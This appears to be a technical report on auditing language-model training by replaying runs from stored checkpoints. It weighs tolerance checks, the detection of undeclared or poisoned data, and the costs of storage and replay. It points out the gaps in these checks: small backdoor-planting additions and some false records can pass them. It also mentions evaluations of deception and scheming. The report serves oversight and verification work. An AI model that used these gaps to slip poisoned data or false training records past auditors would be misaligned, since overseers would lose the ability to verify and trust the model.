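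*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports something similar for the weights of released variants of a 160-million-weight Pythia model. These variants shared the original's starting weights and data order, but by step 143,000 their weights were about as far from the original's as those of variants trained on the data in a different order. The paper calls the same-order variants a "perturbed reproduction", so something larger than rounding may have caused the divergence.

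Average scores may change much less. *From Acting to Learning* (2026) describes four repeat trainings of AI agents with the same seeds on the same physical GPUs. All four gave different final weights, but the agents' success rates changed by 0, 1.6, 1.6 and 4.7 percentage points. In a test of 64 tasks, these changes would correspond to zero, one, one and three tasks.

### Why a replay can stay closer than a re-run

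A re-run from the beginning can drift from the original throughout training, whereas a replay starts from an exact stored state and only needs to run until the next one. In the toy run, any error that builds up between steps 400 and 500 disappears when the auditor loads the stored state at step 500 to replay the next stretch. The possible drift therefore depends on the checkpoint interval, not the length of the run.

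When Jia and colleagues developed Proof-of-Learning in 2021, they measured how the error in reproduced weights depends on the length of the replay. They replayed a 78,000-step training run of ResNet-20 and divided the distance between the replayed and recorded weights by the distance between two independently trained models. The largest error was 0.001 when each replay covered a single step and 0.955 when one replay covered the whole run, which is almost as far away as an unrelated model.

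Deterministic settings reduced the error over the whole run to 0.569, but didn't help with the larger ResNet-50. For ResNet-20, restarting from a stored state after every pass through the data (390 steps) worked better than deterministic settings.

An auditor has to measure the drift over an interval as long as the one actually used, because the drift over 1,000 steps can't be calculated from a test over ten. In a simple unstable system, an error grows by the same factor at every step, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially.

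The perturbation experiments and an experiment with honest replays both suggest that early training may need shorter intervals between checkpoints. In *OVIG*, a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared honest replays on different kinds of GPU and found that the differences were usually largest early in training. A developer could store the toy run's state every 20 steps up to step 100 and every 100 steps after that, which would add only four checkpoints.

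The start of fine-tuning may need the same treatment, even if pre-training was stable by the end. In Kwok and colleagues' BERT experiments, earlier changes during fine-tuning consistently led to larger barriers. Unstable stretches of training may also need it. Jia and colleagues found that the learning rate had little effect on replay error until they raised it to 1, when the error increased sharply, perhaps because training had become unstable.

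### Which claims need which level of agreement

Zhou and colleagues, who built the debugging system OpGuard, distinguish three levels of agreement between training runs. Two runs can behave alike, with similar accuracy or loss curves. Their numbers can differ by less than a set tolerance. Or their numbers can be bitwise identical.

Zhou and colleagues consider approximate agreement between two runs too ambiguous for finding bugs. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's output scores but a sign of a serious error in the loss. A larger tolerance gives fewer false alarms but can hide a small, systematic fault, such as a few missing rows in a gradient.

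For an audit, the level needed depends on the claim:

| Claim about the toy run | Similar behaviour | Numerically close weights | Bitwise identical weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored about 60% on a benchmark at step 437 | Often enough, with a wide margin of error | Enough, with a measured margin of error | Enough |
| A capability crossed a threshold between steps 440 and 460 | Not enough | Enough if repeated replays agree | Enough |
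| The model showed a rare behaviour at step 437 | Not enough | Suggestive | Enough, if the auditor tests the model often enough |
| The developer used no undeclared data between steps 400 and 500 | Not enough | Can rule out only large additions | Enough for those steps |

The last column assumes that the stored states and records are genuine.

**Average scores** are the easiest to recover, because small errors on individual questions partly cancel out. The clearest evidence comes from running a finished model on different hardware. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran a language model with 1.7 billion weights on two kinds of GPU. The text differed in more than half of the responses, but accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point, and all nine of the main results that the researchers rechecked held. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) tested diffusion language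 models, which generate text by refining many words at once. Changing the GPU type, number format or batch size barely affected average accuracy but did change answers to individual questions. Neither study changed the weights, so an auditor still has to measure how much scores vary between replays.

A model's average accuracy can look normal even if someone manipulated its training. Su and colleagues manipulated the training of an image classifier to make it give chosen wrong answers to ten test images. All ten manipulations succeeded, but accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. They also succeeded in all ten attempts on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and its accuracy changed by 0.024 percentage points.

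It is harder to establish **when a capability appeared** during training. The comparison of Pythia runs with different seeds showed that a fresh run isn't enough, but a close replay is more informative. If the model lacks the capability at step 400 and has it at step 500, the auditor can replay training from step 400 several times and see where each replay crosses the threshold.

How precisely the auditor can date a capability depends partly on how fast it grows. If the score rises by one percentage point every ten steps, an error of two points moves the threshold crossing by 20 steps. If the score rises by ten points per step, the same error moves the crossing by a fifth of a step. But a sudden jump can happen at a different time in each replay, so the auditor needs more than one replay.

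An auditor can miss a rare behaviour even with the exact weights. If a model misbehaves in one response out of 1,000, an auditor who tests 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of seeing it. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 responses. With approximate weights, the rate may also differ from the original model's. Finding the behaviour in a replay shows that training from that stored state on that data can produce it, but not that the original model had it. Failing to find it in a replay doesn't show that the original model lacked it either.

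If a model was trained on undeclared data, its recorded weights will differ from those produced by replaying the run with only the declared data. An approximate replay can reveal this only if the difference is larger than normally occurs when all the data were declared, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to allow.

### How tolerance checks decide what is close enough

In Jia and colleagues' Proof-of-Learning, the limit on the distance between the replayed and recorded weights has to be above the largest error in honest replays and below the distance between two independently trained models. In the ResNet-20 test with one-step replays, any limit between 0.001 and 1 met both conditions. With such a wide range, a verifier can easily choose a limit that accepts honest work, but can't tell from the range which limit would catch a small deviation.

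Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compare the error with the amount of training in the segment:

error = distance between the replayed and recorded end weights ÷ average distance that the replay and the original moved

If the original and the replay both move a distance of 2 from step 400 to step 500 and end 0.1 apart, the error is 0.1/2 = 0.05. An error of 1 would mean that the replay ended as far from the original as the weights had moved.

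Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They secretly added either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to a single segment. In both cases, a replay with only the declared data ended further from the recorded weights than replays of honestly declared training did. Approximate replay can therefore detect large enough additions of undeclared data without matching every bit. Choi and colleagues say their methods can't catch small additions, such as the examples needed to plant a backdoor.

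They also offer a less compute-intensive test for the opposite problem, in which a developer declares data it didn't use. A model usually memorizes its most recent training data best, so its loss on those examples should be unusually low at the next checkpoint. Checking 1% of the data in each segment, along with the order of the data, takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. This test needs no replay, but it can't find undeclared examples because the verifier doesn't have them.

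Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights because limits on the size of each update can hide a deviation in the weights. Their verifier replays an interval, then computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once with the replayed end weights and once with the recorded ones. They sort the differences between the two gradients by size and set a separate limit at many points in the ranking, such as the median and the 90th percentile, because a single distance might hide a large difference in a few places.

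They set these limits with honest replays on ten kinds of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Limits based on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. For actual use, Su and colleagues make the limits three times as wide. Even these wider limits rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals when reused under different conditions. The worst result came from applying limits measured on one dataset to another.

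In tests over intervals of up to 4,000 steps, the wider limits caught every example of four kinds of deviation, including leaving out one of ten microbatches and changing a single input token. In one-step replays, the deviations exceeded the limits by an average factor of 700 to 2.4 million, depending on the model and the deviation. But the main language-model tests compared gradients for only about 25 million of the 4 billion weights. Su and colleagues warn that the limits may not hold after a substantial change to the model, training settings, software or hardware.

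In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), each verifier measures their own replay error by training a reference model and replaying parts of that training. The verifier sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error, then replays ten randomly chosen segments of the developer's run. There is also a separate check for unusual patterns in the recorded gradients.

SciCheck's results depended on how well the model's operations repeated. It rejected no honest runs for two simple kinds of network, but it rejected 4.4% of honest runs for a convolutional network whose GPU operations were not exactly repeatable. The tolerance for that network ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's reference run. At 0.84, a segment passes even if its recorded final weights are off by 84% of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

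SciCheck caught every run in which at least a tenth of the examples had false labels. It missed 31% to 47% of the runs in which a tenth of the training had never taken place, mostly because none of the ten segments fell in that part. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that it would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of detecting tampering with one segment. Their largest model had about 500,000 weights, so their error rates may not apply to a large language model.

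False training records have passed some tolerance checks. In Su and colleagues' tests, a limit on weight distance generally missed more false records as the interval grew.

### How to use several approximate replays

A single approximate replay gives no sense of its own error. An auditor who wants to know about step 437 can get a rough measure by replaying the interval several times:

1. **Replay from step 400 to step 500 at least five times.** Save the weights at step 437 and any other steps of interest.
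2. **Make sure that the replays vary.** A deterministic machine will give the same result five times, even if that result is far from the original. The auditor can use different chips or kernels, or change a few weights at step 400 by about the size of a rounding error.
3. **Compare each end with the stored checkpoint at step 500.** Use both the weights and the results of the tests that matter to the audit.
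4. **Test all the regenerated models.** Run the same tests on the stored checkpoints at steps 400 and 500.
5. **Report every result.** The replay that ends closest to step 500 is not necessarily the most accurate at step 437.

The comparison in the third step can reveal a systematic error. Suppose the five replays end within 1% of one another but all lie 20% away from the stored checkpoint, with both figures taken as a percentage of the distance the weights moved. Ordinary variation between replays is unlikely to explain that gap, so the auditor should find the cause before relying on the regenerated models.

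Here is an invented example in which the replays look reasonable:

| Replay | Distance from stored weights at step 500 | Score at step 437 | Step at which the score passed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 41% | 446 |
| 2 | 5% | 38% | 449 |
| 3 | 4% | 44% | 443 |
| 4 | 6% | 36% | 452 |
| 5 | 5% | 42% | 445 |

The auditor could report that the replays scored between 36% and 44% at step 437 and crossed the threshold between steps 443 and 452. It would be misleading to report only the average of 40%, or to say that the original model crossed the threshold at step 447.

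The original result may also lie outside the range of the five replays. If the original run differs from the replays only by the same kind of random variation, it is equally likely to take any place when all six runs are ranked, so it has a one in three chance of coming first or last. With n replays, the chance is 2/(n + 1), so the auditor needs 19 replays to reduce it to 10%. Five replays are enough to show whether the results vary a lot, but not to set firm limits on what the original model did.

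The same reasoning applies to a behaviour that some runs show and others don't. If exactly one of the six runs has the behaviour, there is a one in six chance that it is the original. Five replays without it are reassuring, but they don't prove the original model was safe.

### Why a good match at step 500 doesn't settle step 437

An exact match at step 500 is good evidence for all the states since step 400, but an approximate match is not, because runs that have diverged can become similar again.

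Suppose the original model learned to write working attacks at step 430, but a replay learned at step 460. A test at step 437 would find the capability only in the original model, while a test at step 500 would find both models equally capable. Comparing the weights at step 500 could also miss the difference, because a weight might rise from 1.00 to 1.10 in both runs, but mostly before step 437 in one and mostly after it in the other.

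Networks that end training in similar states can still differ internally. Kwok and colleagues found somewhat different internal representations in networks with no loss barrier between them, probably because such networks can treat individual examples differently.

A poor match at step 500 doesn't prove that the replay was wrong at step 437, because it may have drifted only afterwards. In general, the auditor can trust step 405 more than step 495, because a replay that starts at step 400 has had only five steps to drift by step 405.

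The auditor can check the steps between stored checkpoints against measurements from the original run. If the log gives a loss of 2.314 at step 437 and the replays give values from 2.313 to 2.315, the replays pass the check at that step. If they give values from 2.35 to 2.37, the auditor should be suspicious even if the replays end close to the stored checkpoint. Ma and colleagues' experiments with faulty chips showed that a matching loss is still weak evidence about the weights. The developer could make the check more useful by also recording the results of a few short capability tests during training.

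### Scientific questions and accusations

For many scientific questions, approximate weights are enough. A researcher who wants to know whether a batch of data teaches a model to deceive is usually interested in what that data tends to do, and the original run is only one example. Several approximate replays can even be more informative than an exact one. If the models in five approximate replays all become deceptive during the same interval, the result probably doesn't depend on rounding. If only two do, chance probably played a part in the original result. An exact replay can't show this because it always gives the original result.

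Small error rates become a serious problem when a mismatch is used to accuse a particular developer. Suppose a tolerance check wrongly rejects 1.1% of honest intervals, as in Su and colleagues' worst case. If the errors are independent, an honest run with 100 intervals has a 67% chance of at least one false alarm. The developer can also reasonably ask why the auditor chose that tolerance and whether different hardware explains the mismatch. Exact replay removes both objections, although a hardware error in the original run could still explain a mismatch.

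Some discrepancies are too large for rounding to plausibly explain. If honest replays on many chips all stay within a narrow limit and the developer's record exceeds it by a factor of 700, the auditor has strong evidence that the record doesn't describe the training that took place. But the mismatch could come from a missing setting, a software bug or a faulty chip, so the auditor would need more evidence to accuse the developer of cheating.

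An approximate match can't fully clear a developer either, because a few poisoned examples might change the weights by less than the tolerance. A claim that the developer used no undeclared data therefore needs an exact match at every step it covers.

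## When is replay cheaper than storing more checkpoints?

A full-state checkpoint uses disk space for as long as the developer keeps it, while replaying a step uses GPU time. Storing fewer checkpoints saves money at first but makes every later request more expensive. The best compromise depends heavily on the number of requests, which nobody knows when training starts.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a run has T steps, the developer stores a full state every k steps, and auditors later ask for the states at R random steps. If storing one full state costs c and replaying one step costs r, the total cost is about

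cT/k + Rrk/2

The run leaves T/k stored states, so cT/k is the cost of storage. Each request means replaying about k/2 steps on average, so R requests cost Rrk/2. Doubling the interval halves the storage cost and doubles the replay cost. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

k = √(2cT / (Rr))

The developer doesn't have to hit this value exactly, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by only 25%. For example, a developer who plans for 100 requests and receives 400 ends up with an interval twice as long as it should have been. If in doubt, saving too often is safer, because the developer can delete surplus checkpoints later but can only recreate missing ones by replay.

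The model leaves out the time needed to start the program, load a checkpoint and check the result. Xia and colleagues include these in their cost formula for ReplayAudit, but found that replay took most of the time. Loading a checkpoint took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for each replayed step. Their checkpoints were only 61 MB and already in memory, so loading a large model would take far longer.

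Writing checkpoints also takes time during the original run. Xia and colleagues estimate that saving every five steps took up 0.96% of the training time for a model with 7 billion weights and 1.51% for one with 14 billion. Saving every step or every second step would have exceeded their limit of 2%. Large runs already save full states regularly to recover from failures, so their main extra cost is storing the files.

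### A model with 70 billion weights

This example uses round numbers for a large language model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the run | 15 trillion tokens ÷ 16 million per step | 937,500 |
| Size of a full state | 70 billion weights × 14 bytes | 980 GB |
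| Storing it for five years | 980 GB × $0.02 per month × 60 months | $1,176 |
| Operations per step | 6 × 70 billion × 16 million | 6.72 × 10^18 |
| GPU time per step | Operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) | 4.67 hours |
| Replaying one step | 4.67 hours × $2 | $9.33 |
| Original run | 937,500 × $9.33 | $8.75 million |

For 100 requests, the cheapest checkpoint interval is 1,537 steps. At that interval, the developer keeps about 610 full states, and storage and replay cost about $0.72 million each, or $1.43 million together. Storing the full state after every step would cost $1.1 billion.

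The assumed speed is realistic for a well-tuned program. Donaghy and colleagues measured ordinary PyTorch on one machine at 40.5% of an H100's nominal 10^15 operations per second, or about 4 × 10^14. On six machines with a slow network, PyTorch reached only 26.6%, and at that speed each step in the example would cost about $14.

A price of $2 per GPU-hour is now too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, a step costs $12.79 and the original run $12 million. The best interval shrinks to 1,313 steps, and the total for storage and replay rises to $1.68 million. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. If both prices held, a B200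 would have to train about 3.5 times as fast as an H100 to match its cost per step. The calculations below still use $2 so that they can be compared with the table.

The storage price is also an assumption, and it matters just as much. If the developer moved the checkpoints to an archive at a tenth of the price, the best interval would fall to 486 steps and the total cost to $0.45 million.

At the original prices, storing a full state for five years costs as much as replaying 126 steps. Model size doesn't change this number, because both costs grow in proportion to the number of weights. The number falls with more tokens per step, because a larger batch makes each step more expensive to replay without making the state larger.

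Replay compares better with storage for mixture-of-experts models, because every weight has to be stored but only some of them process each token. If a tenth of the weights were active at a time, replaying a step would cost about a tenth as much, and the total for 100 requests would fall from $1.43 million to $0.45 million.

By contrast, storage hardly matters when fine-tuning a small set of added weights. Xia and colleagues' cost model for a 200-step run uses checkpoints of 39 MB. Saving every tenth state takes 0.77 GiB and means replaying 5.5 steps on average, counting the requested step. Saving every hundredth takes 0.11 GiB and raises the average to 50.5 steps. Keeping all 200 states for five years would cost only about nine dollars at the prices above. A developer may still want replay to prove how the training was done.

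### Paying for a repeatable run

Exact replay also requires a deterministic original run, and measured slowdowns from determinism range from almost nothing to more than fivefold. In the example, a 10% slowdown adds $0.9 million to the cost of training, more than the developer spends on storing checkpoints. A fivefold slowdown adds $35 million.

The slower program also makes each replayed step more expensive, which shortens the best interval. This table gives the total cost in millions of dollars, with the best interval for each case:

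| Requests | 10% slowdown, already paid for | 10% slowdown, paid for by the audit | Fivefold cost, paid for by the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 36.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 38.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 45.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.0 | 15.9 | 67.1 |

The second column applies to developers who already train deterministically to find bugs and faulty chips. They would have paid for the slowdown anyway, so an audit adds only the cost of storage and replay.

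The total cost of storage and replay grows with the square root of the number of requests, so a hundred times as many requests cost only ten times as much.

The last row also shows a limit of the model. If the auditor knows all 10,000 steps in advance, an engineer can replay the whole run once from the beginning and save the weights at each requested step. With a 10% slowdown, this costs $9.6 million, less than the $15 million in the table, and needs only one stored state. A single full replay becomes cheaper at about 4,100 requests.

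A developer could avoid the slowdown by accepting approximate replays, but the auditor would then have to replay each interval several times. Five replays of a whole interval take ten times as much computing as one exact replay to a random step within it. For 100 requests, storage and replay would then cost $4.5 million, so paying $0.9 million for a repeatable run is cheaper. The repeatable run becomes the cheaper choice at about nine requests.

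### Saving only the weights

The alternative to replay is to save the weights more often without the rest of the training state. At 2 bytes per weight, a weights-only checkpoint of the example model takes up 140 GB, a seventh as much as the full training state, and costs $168 to store for five years. Saving one every 100 steps produces 9,375 checkpoints, or 1.3 million GB, and storing them for five years costs $1.6 million.

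This cost doesn't change with the number of requests, and it doesn't require a deterministic run. Replay is cheaper only if there are few requests or the developer has already paid for determinism:

- If the run is already deterministic, with a 10% slowdown, replay is cheaper for up to about 110 requests.
- If the audit has to pay for that slowdown, replay is cheaper for up to about 20 requests.
- If determinism makes training five times as expensive and the audit has to pay for it, replay is never cheaper.

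These comparisons assume that a checkpoint from a nearby step is good enough for the auditor. With weights saved every 100 steps, a random step is on average 25 steps from the nearest checkpoint and never more than 50. That is close enough to plot how a capability grew over the run, but it may not be close enough to find the data responsible for a sudden change, because the 100 steps between checkpoints contain 1.6 billion tokens.

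If the auditor needs the exact step, however, replay is cheaper. Saving the weights after every step would cost $158 million, while 100 exact replays with a 10% slowdown would cost $2.4 million. Even with the fivefold cost, replay would total $38 million. For that amount, the developer could save the weights about every four steps, which some auditors might prefer because they could test any of those copies immediately.

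At the prices used here, Open-1B's deterministic training run cost about $64,000 for 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, roughly $54,000 more than ordinary PyTorch would have. Storing its full state from every hundredth step for five years adds about $16,000. Saving the weights after each of its 80,957 steps would have cost about $313,000, so replay was a cheaper way to make every step available. Saving the weights every 100 steps, however, would have cost only about $3,000.

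A developer can also combine the two kinds of checkpoint. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-weight model saves the weights every 100 steps and the full state every 10,000. The full states add only $110,000 to the $1.6 million. The auditor uses the weights to find the 100 steps in which a behaviour appeared, then asks for a replay of those steps. Each replay has to cover about 5,000 steps on average and costs $47,000 at ordinary speed, so this works well for a handful of exact requests but badly for hundreds. The auditor can also check the replay against the saved weights every 100 steps.

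### When the requested steps are close together

The cost model assumes random requests, but an auditor looking for the origin of a capability requests steps that are close together. The auditor would have to test up to 11 models to find one step in an interval of 1,537 steps by repeated halving. If all 11 replays started from the same stored state and each covered half the interval, they would cost about $79,000 in total.

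It is cheaper to replay the interval once, for $14,300, and save the weights after each step. The 1,537 copies take up about 215,000 GB, which costs $4,300 to store for a month, and the developer can delete them after the tests. The developer can afford a longer checkpoint interval for this kind of search because one replay serves many requests.

Audit software doesn't always share work this way. When Xia and colleagues had ReplayAudit check every step of a 100-step run, it replayed 395 steps because it restarted from a checkpoint for each step and sometimes repeated the preceding interval to check an earlier loss. They suggest sharing replays between checks.

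### Visiting every state in reverse

Some calculations need every state of a training run in reverse order. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses metagradients, which are gradients taken through the whole training run. A metagradient measures how small changes to the training setup would affect the finished model, such as how its loss on a test would change if one training example counted slightly more. Computing it means working backwards through the run, using the training state from each step.

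Storing every state would take too much space. Saving every other state and replaying the rest would halve the storage at the cost of T/2 extra steps. The algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues developed, called REPLAY, saves much more by dividing the run again and again. In a run of 1,000 steps, with each stretch divided into ten, it works like this:

1. Train from the beginning and save the states at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
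2. Go to the last of these, replay from step 900, and save every tenth state up to 990.
3. Replay from step 990 and save every state up to 999.
4. Use these ten states in reverse order and delete them.
5. Replay from step 980 to get the next ten, and continue in this way back to the start.

The algorithm never holds more than 30 states at once. Each of the three levels replays at most 1,000 steps in total, so the extra work is about three training runs.

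In general, if each stretch is divided into b parts, the run has about log_b(T) levels. The algorithm stores at most b × log_b(T) states and needs about log_b(T) extra training runs. (Engstrom and colleagues call the number of parts k, which here stands for the checkpoint interval.) For the 70-billion-weight model, the choice of b gives these results:

| Parts per stretch (b) | States stored at once | Storage needed | Extra training runs | Cost of the extra runs |
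|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 60 | 59,000 GB | About 6 | $52 million |
| 100 | About 300 | 290,000 GB | About 3 | $26 million |
| 970 | About 1,940 | 1.9 million GB | About 2 | $17 million |

The developer needs this storage only while the algorithm runs. Even so, REPLAY is a poor choice for an auditor who wants 100 particular states, since replaying from evenly spaced checkpoints costs $0.7 million. An auditor who wants to visit every state in forward order doesn't need REPLAY either, because one ordinary replay does that while storing only the current state.

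An auditor might want metagradients to find out which examples in the whole run pushed the model towards a certain behaviour. But Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients of standard training programs were often infinite and generally unhelpful. To get useful ones, they had to change the training, which an auditor can't do for a finished run. They used the method on models with up to 2 billion weights.

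### How much compression helps

The weights change only slightly between neighbouring checkpoints, so a developer can store the first checkpoint in full and only the differences after that. The simplest way to find the differences is to compare the two checkpoints bit by bit, but a tiny change in a weight can change many of its bits. In one 16-bit format, 1 and the largest number below it differ in 11 bits.

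*ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) avoids this by numbering all the values of a number format in order, so that neighbouring values differ by 1, and storing how many places each weight has moved. It also uses the size of the old weight to predict the size of the move, which makes the result shorter still. The compression is lossless.

These are the sizes of the compressed differences, as a share of the original weights:

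| Model | Number format | Steps between checkpoints | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, near the end of training | 16-bit | 1,000 | 33% |
| BLOOM, across training | 16-bit | 5,000 | 53% |
| BLOOM, across training | 16-bit | 10,000 | 57% |
| Pythia 70M | 16-bit | 1,000 | 60% |
| MultiBERTs, near the end of training | 32-bit | 20,000 | 79% |

The differences compress better when the checkpoints are close together and when training is nearly finished, because the weights have changed less between checkpoints. For BLOOM checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, the compressed size fell from 67% early in training to 46% at the end. Increasingly, what remains is the last digits of each difference, which are almost random and hardly compress, so the 32-bit weights compress worst.

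An older, simpler method achieved similar compression. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) compared 16-bit checkpoints of Amber, an open language model, bit by bit and compressed the differences to as little as 38% of their original size late in training. Srinivasan Ashok got 42% for a different pair of Amber checkpoints.

If the 70-billion-weight model compressed like BLOOM, weights-only checkpoints every 100 steps would cost between $0.5 million and $0.9 million instead of $1.6 million. The range is rough because nobody has tested ULPack on checkpoints that close together, and the 33% figure covers only the last 3% of BLOOM's training. The developer would also have to store a complete copy from time to time, because otherwise opening the last checkpoint would mean decoding all 9,374 before it. If one checkpoint in every 20 were a complete copy and the others were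 compressed to 40% of full size, the average would be 43% of full size.

Compression helps replay much less, because the 16-bit weights make up only 2 of the 14 bytes in the full state. Compressing them to a third of their size saves about 10% of the storage. The best interval would shorten slightly, and the total cost of storage and replay would fall by only 5%.

The other 12 bytes are the optimizer state, which Srinivasan Ashok did not test. *BitSnap* (2025) reports a 16-fold reduction for the weights of GPT models and a twofold reduction for the optimizer state. But it compresses the optimizer state by grouping the values and replacing each one with an 8-bit approximation. Training can continue from such a checkpoint, but because the original values are lost, an exact replay can start from it only if the original run also restarted from it. A lossless method that halved the full state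 would reduce the total cost of storage and replay by 29%.

### How long the auditor has to wait

An auditor can test a stored checkpoint as soon as it is loaded, but has to wait for a regenerated one. In the example, an average request means replaying about 770 steps, or 3,600 GPU-hours. If the program uses any number of GPUs equally well, the wait depends on how many are available:

| GPUs | Average wait | Longest wait |
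|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 days | 19 days |
| 64 | 2.3 days | 4.7 days |
| 1,024 | 3.5 hours | 7 hours |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |

The cost is the same in every row because more GPUs finish in proportionally less time. Real programs lose some efficiency on large clusters, as PyTorch did in Donaghy and colleagues' tests. Extra GPUs can speed up each step, but the steps of a single replay must still run in order.

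The auditor also needs enough GPUs to hold the model. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. The full state takes 980 GB and the gradients another 140 GB, which fills 14 GPUs before the program has stored any intermediate results. Two machines with eight GPUs each are therefore about the minimum, unless the program moves part of the state to slower memory. Testing the weights needs only two GPUs, which hold the 140 GB with a little room to spare.

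A deadline can matter more than the cost model. Sixteen GPUs can replay about 82 steps in a day. If the auditor has only these 16 and must be able to get any state within a day, the developer has to store a full state every 82 steps, which costs $13 million instead of $0.7 million. Using more GPUs for each request would be much cheaper, as long as the developer has them or lets the weights leave its machines to run on rented ones.

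The auditor may also have to wait for the provider. In AFTUNE, the system for checking fine-tuning on the provider's premises, the provider rebuilds any missing state before the protected processor can start its check. When Jin and colleagues doubled the number of steps in each block from 8 to 16 for a 14-billion-weight model, the longest delay rose from 28 to 40 seconds. Storage fell only from 206 to 179 GB, because saving the weights less often doesn't reduce the data that AFTUNE stores between groups of layers.

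## What would an auditor need in order to run a replay?

To run a replay, an auditor needs the full training state, the batches in their original order, the training code and enough suitable chips. The data and code are among a developer's most closely guarded assets because they show how to build the model. The data may also contain personal details and copyrighted work that the developer has no right to pass on. Testing a stored checkpoint requires much less, since the auditor can send prompts and read the answers while the weights stay on the developer's own machines.

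### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators already test some intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI also says that outside assessors received early checkpoints and release candidates of o3. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 with pre-release checkpoints. In these arrangements, an evaluator can test only the checkpoints that the developer saved and chose to share.

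Other evaluators have seen internal models and documents, which helps them judge a developer's claims about its models but isn't enough to re-run any training. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

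An evaluator working inside an AI developer with an employee's access might be able to watch a replay. Running one would also require permission to load the training data and occupy a cluster for hours or days, which not every employee has.

### Who runs the replay?

| Arrangement | What the auditor has to trust | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replays while the auditor watches | That the machines run the declared code on the declared data | That the auditor keeps quiet about what is on the screens |
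| The auditor replays on the developer's machines | The developer's hardware and system software | That the auditor won't leak code or data |
| A third party replays in a secure facility | The facility's staff and machines | The same, and that nobody can steal the weights from the facility |

How much this trust matters depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Suppose the developer of the toy run deposited a hash of the step 437 weights with a third party during training. If the developer now hands over weights, the auditor can hash them independently, and a match shows that they are the recorded ones. This holds no matter who ran the replay, and even if the developer skipped it and loaded a secret copy of step 437 from disk.

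A match between the replayed and original checkpoints doesn't show that the declared data produced the weights unless the auditor knows what went into the computation. Watching the replay on a screen is weak evidence of that. It is better for the auditor to run the job, but the developer's administrators still control the operating system and drivers. AFTUNE addressed this by running the check inside a protected part of a processor, but that part had too little memory for a large model.

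Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both the developer and the inspector trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the training records. Later, the developer loads the real data, settings and checkpoints into the cluster, where a program checks that they match the hashes and re-runs selected segments. The inspector learns whether the checks passed but never sees the raw data. The US Census Bureau's secure centers, where researchers work with confidential data, are a precedent.

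A trusted cluster protects the data better than the weights. In the example with 70 billion weights, the data for one interval of 1,537 steps takes up about 98 GB, or roughly 1/610 of the dataset. But the replay needs the full state at the start of the interval, which includes a complete copy of the model. A developer might agree to disclose a small sample of its data but refuse to let the weights leave its facilities.

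Shavit acknowledges that keeping a compatible cluster is also difficult, because new chips and software can change the results. Shavit suggests that an inspector could instead ask the developer for more evidence about a segment, such as the weights at several steps between two checkpoints. The developer would regenerate these intermediate checkpoints in its own data center, and a smaller neutral cluster would check them.

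The two approaches could be combined. The developer replays the whole stretch and saves every state, and the auditor then picks a few steps at random for the trusted cluster to repeat. The cluster then needs less computing power, but the sample can miss a single altered step.

### What happens when training data has to be deleted

A replay needs every example in every batch, but a developer may have to delete some examples because people ask for their personal data to be erased, licences expire, or copyright owners demand that their work be taken down. If the developer of the toy run deletes one example from batch 437, an exact replay from step 400 can still recover the states up to step 436. It cannot recover the states from step 437 to step 499, but exact replay can resume from the stored checkpoint at step 500.

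A few deletions do little damage, but the losses grow quickly. A state is recoverable only if no deleted example lies between it and the previous stored checkpoint. If deletions fall at random and the run used each example once, the share of states that replay can no longer recover is about

1 − (1 − e^(−d)) / d

where d is the average number of deleted examples per interval.

| Deleted examples per interval | States that replay can't recover |
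|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

In the toy run, an average of one deletion per interval means ten deletions in total. The 70-billion-weight model has about 610 intervals, so 61,000 deletions would make 99% of its states unrecoverable. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is about four documents in every million. The damage is worse if the run used the same examples several times, because one deletion then affects several intervals. Abdullah X's fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, went through the data five times.

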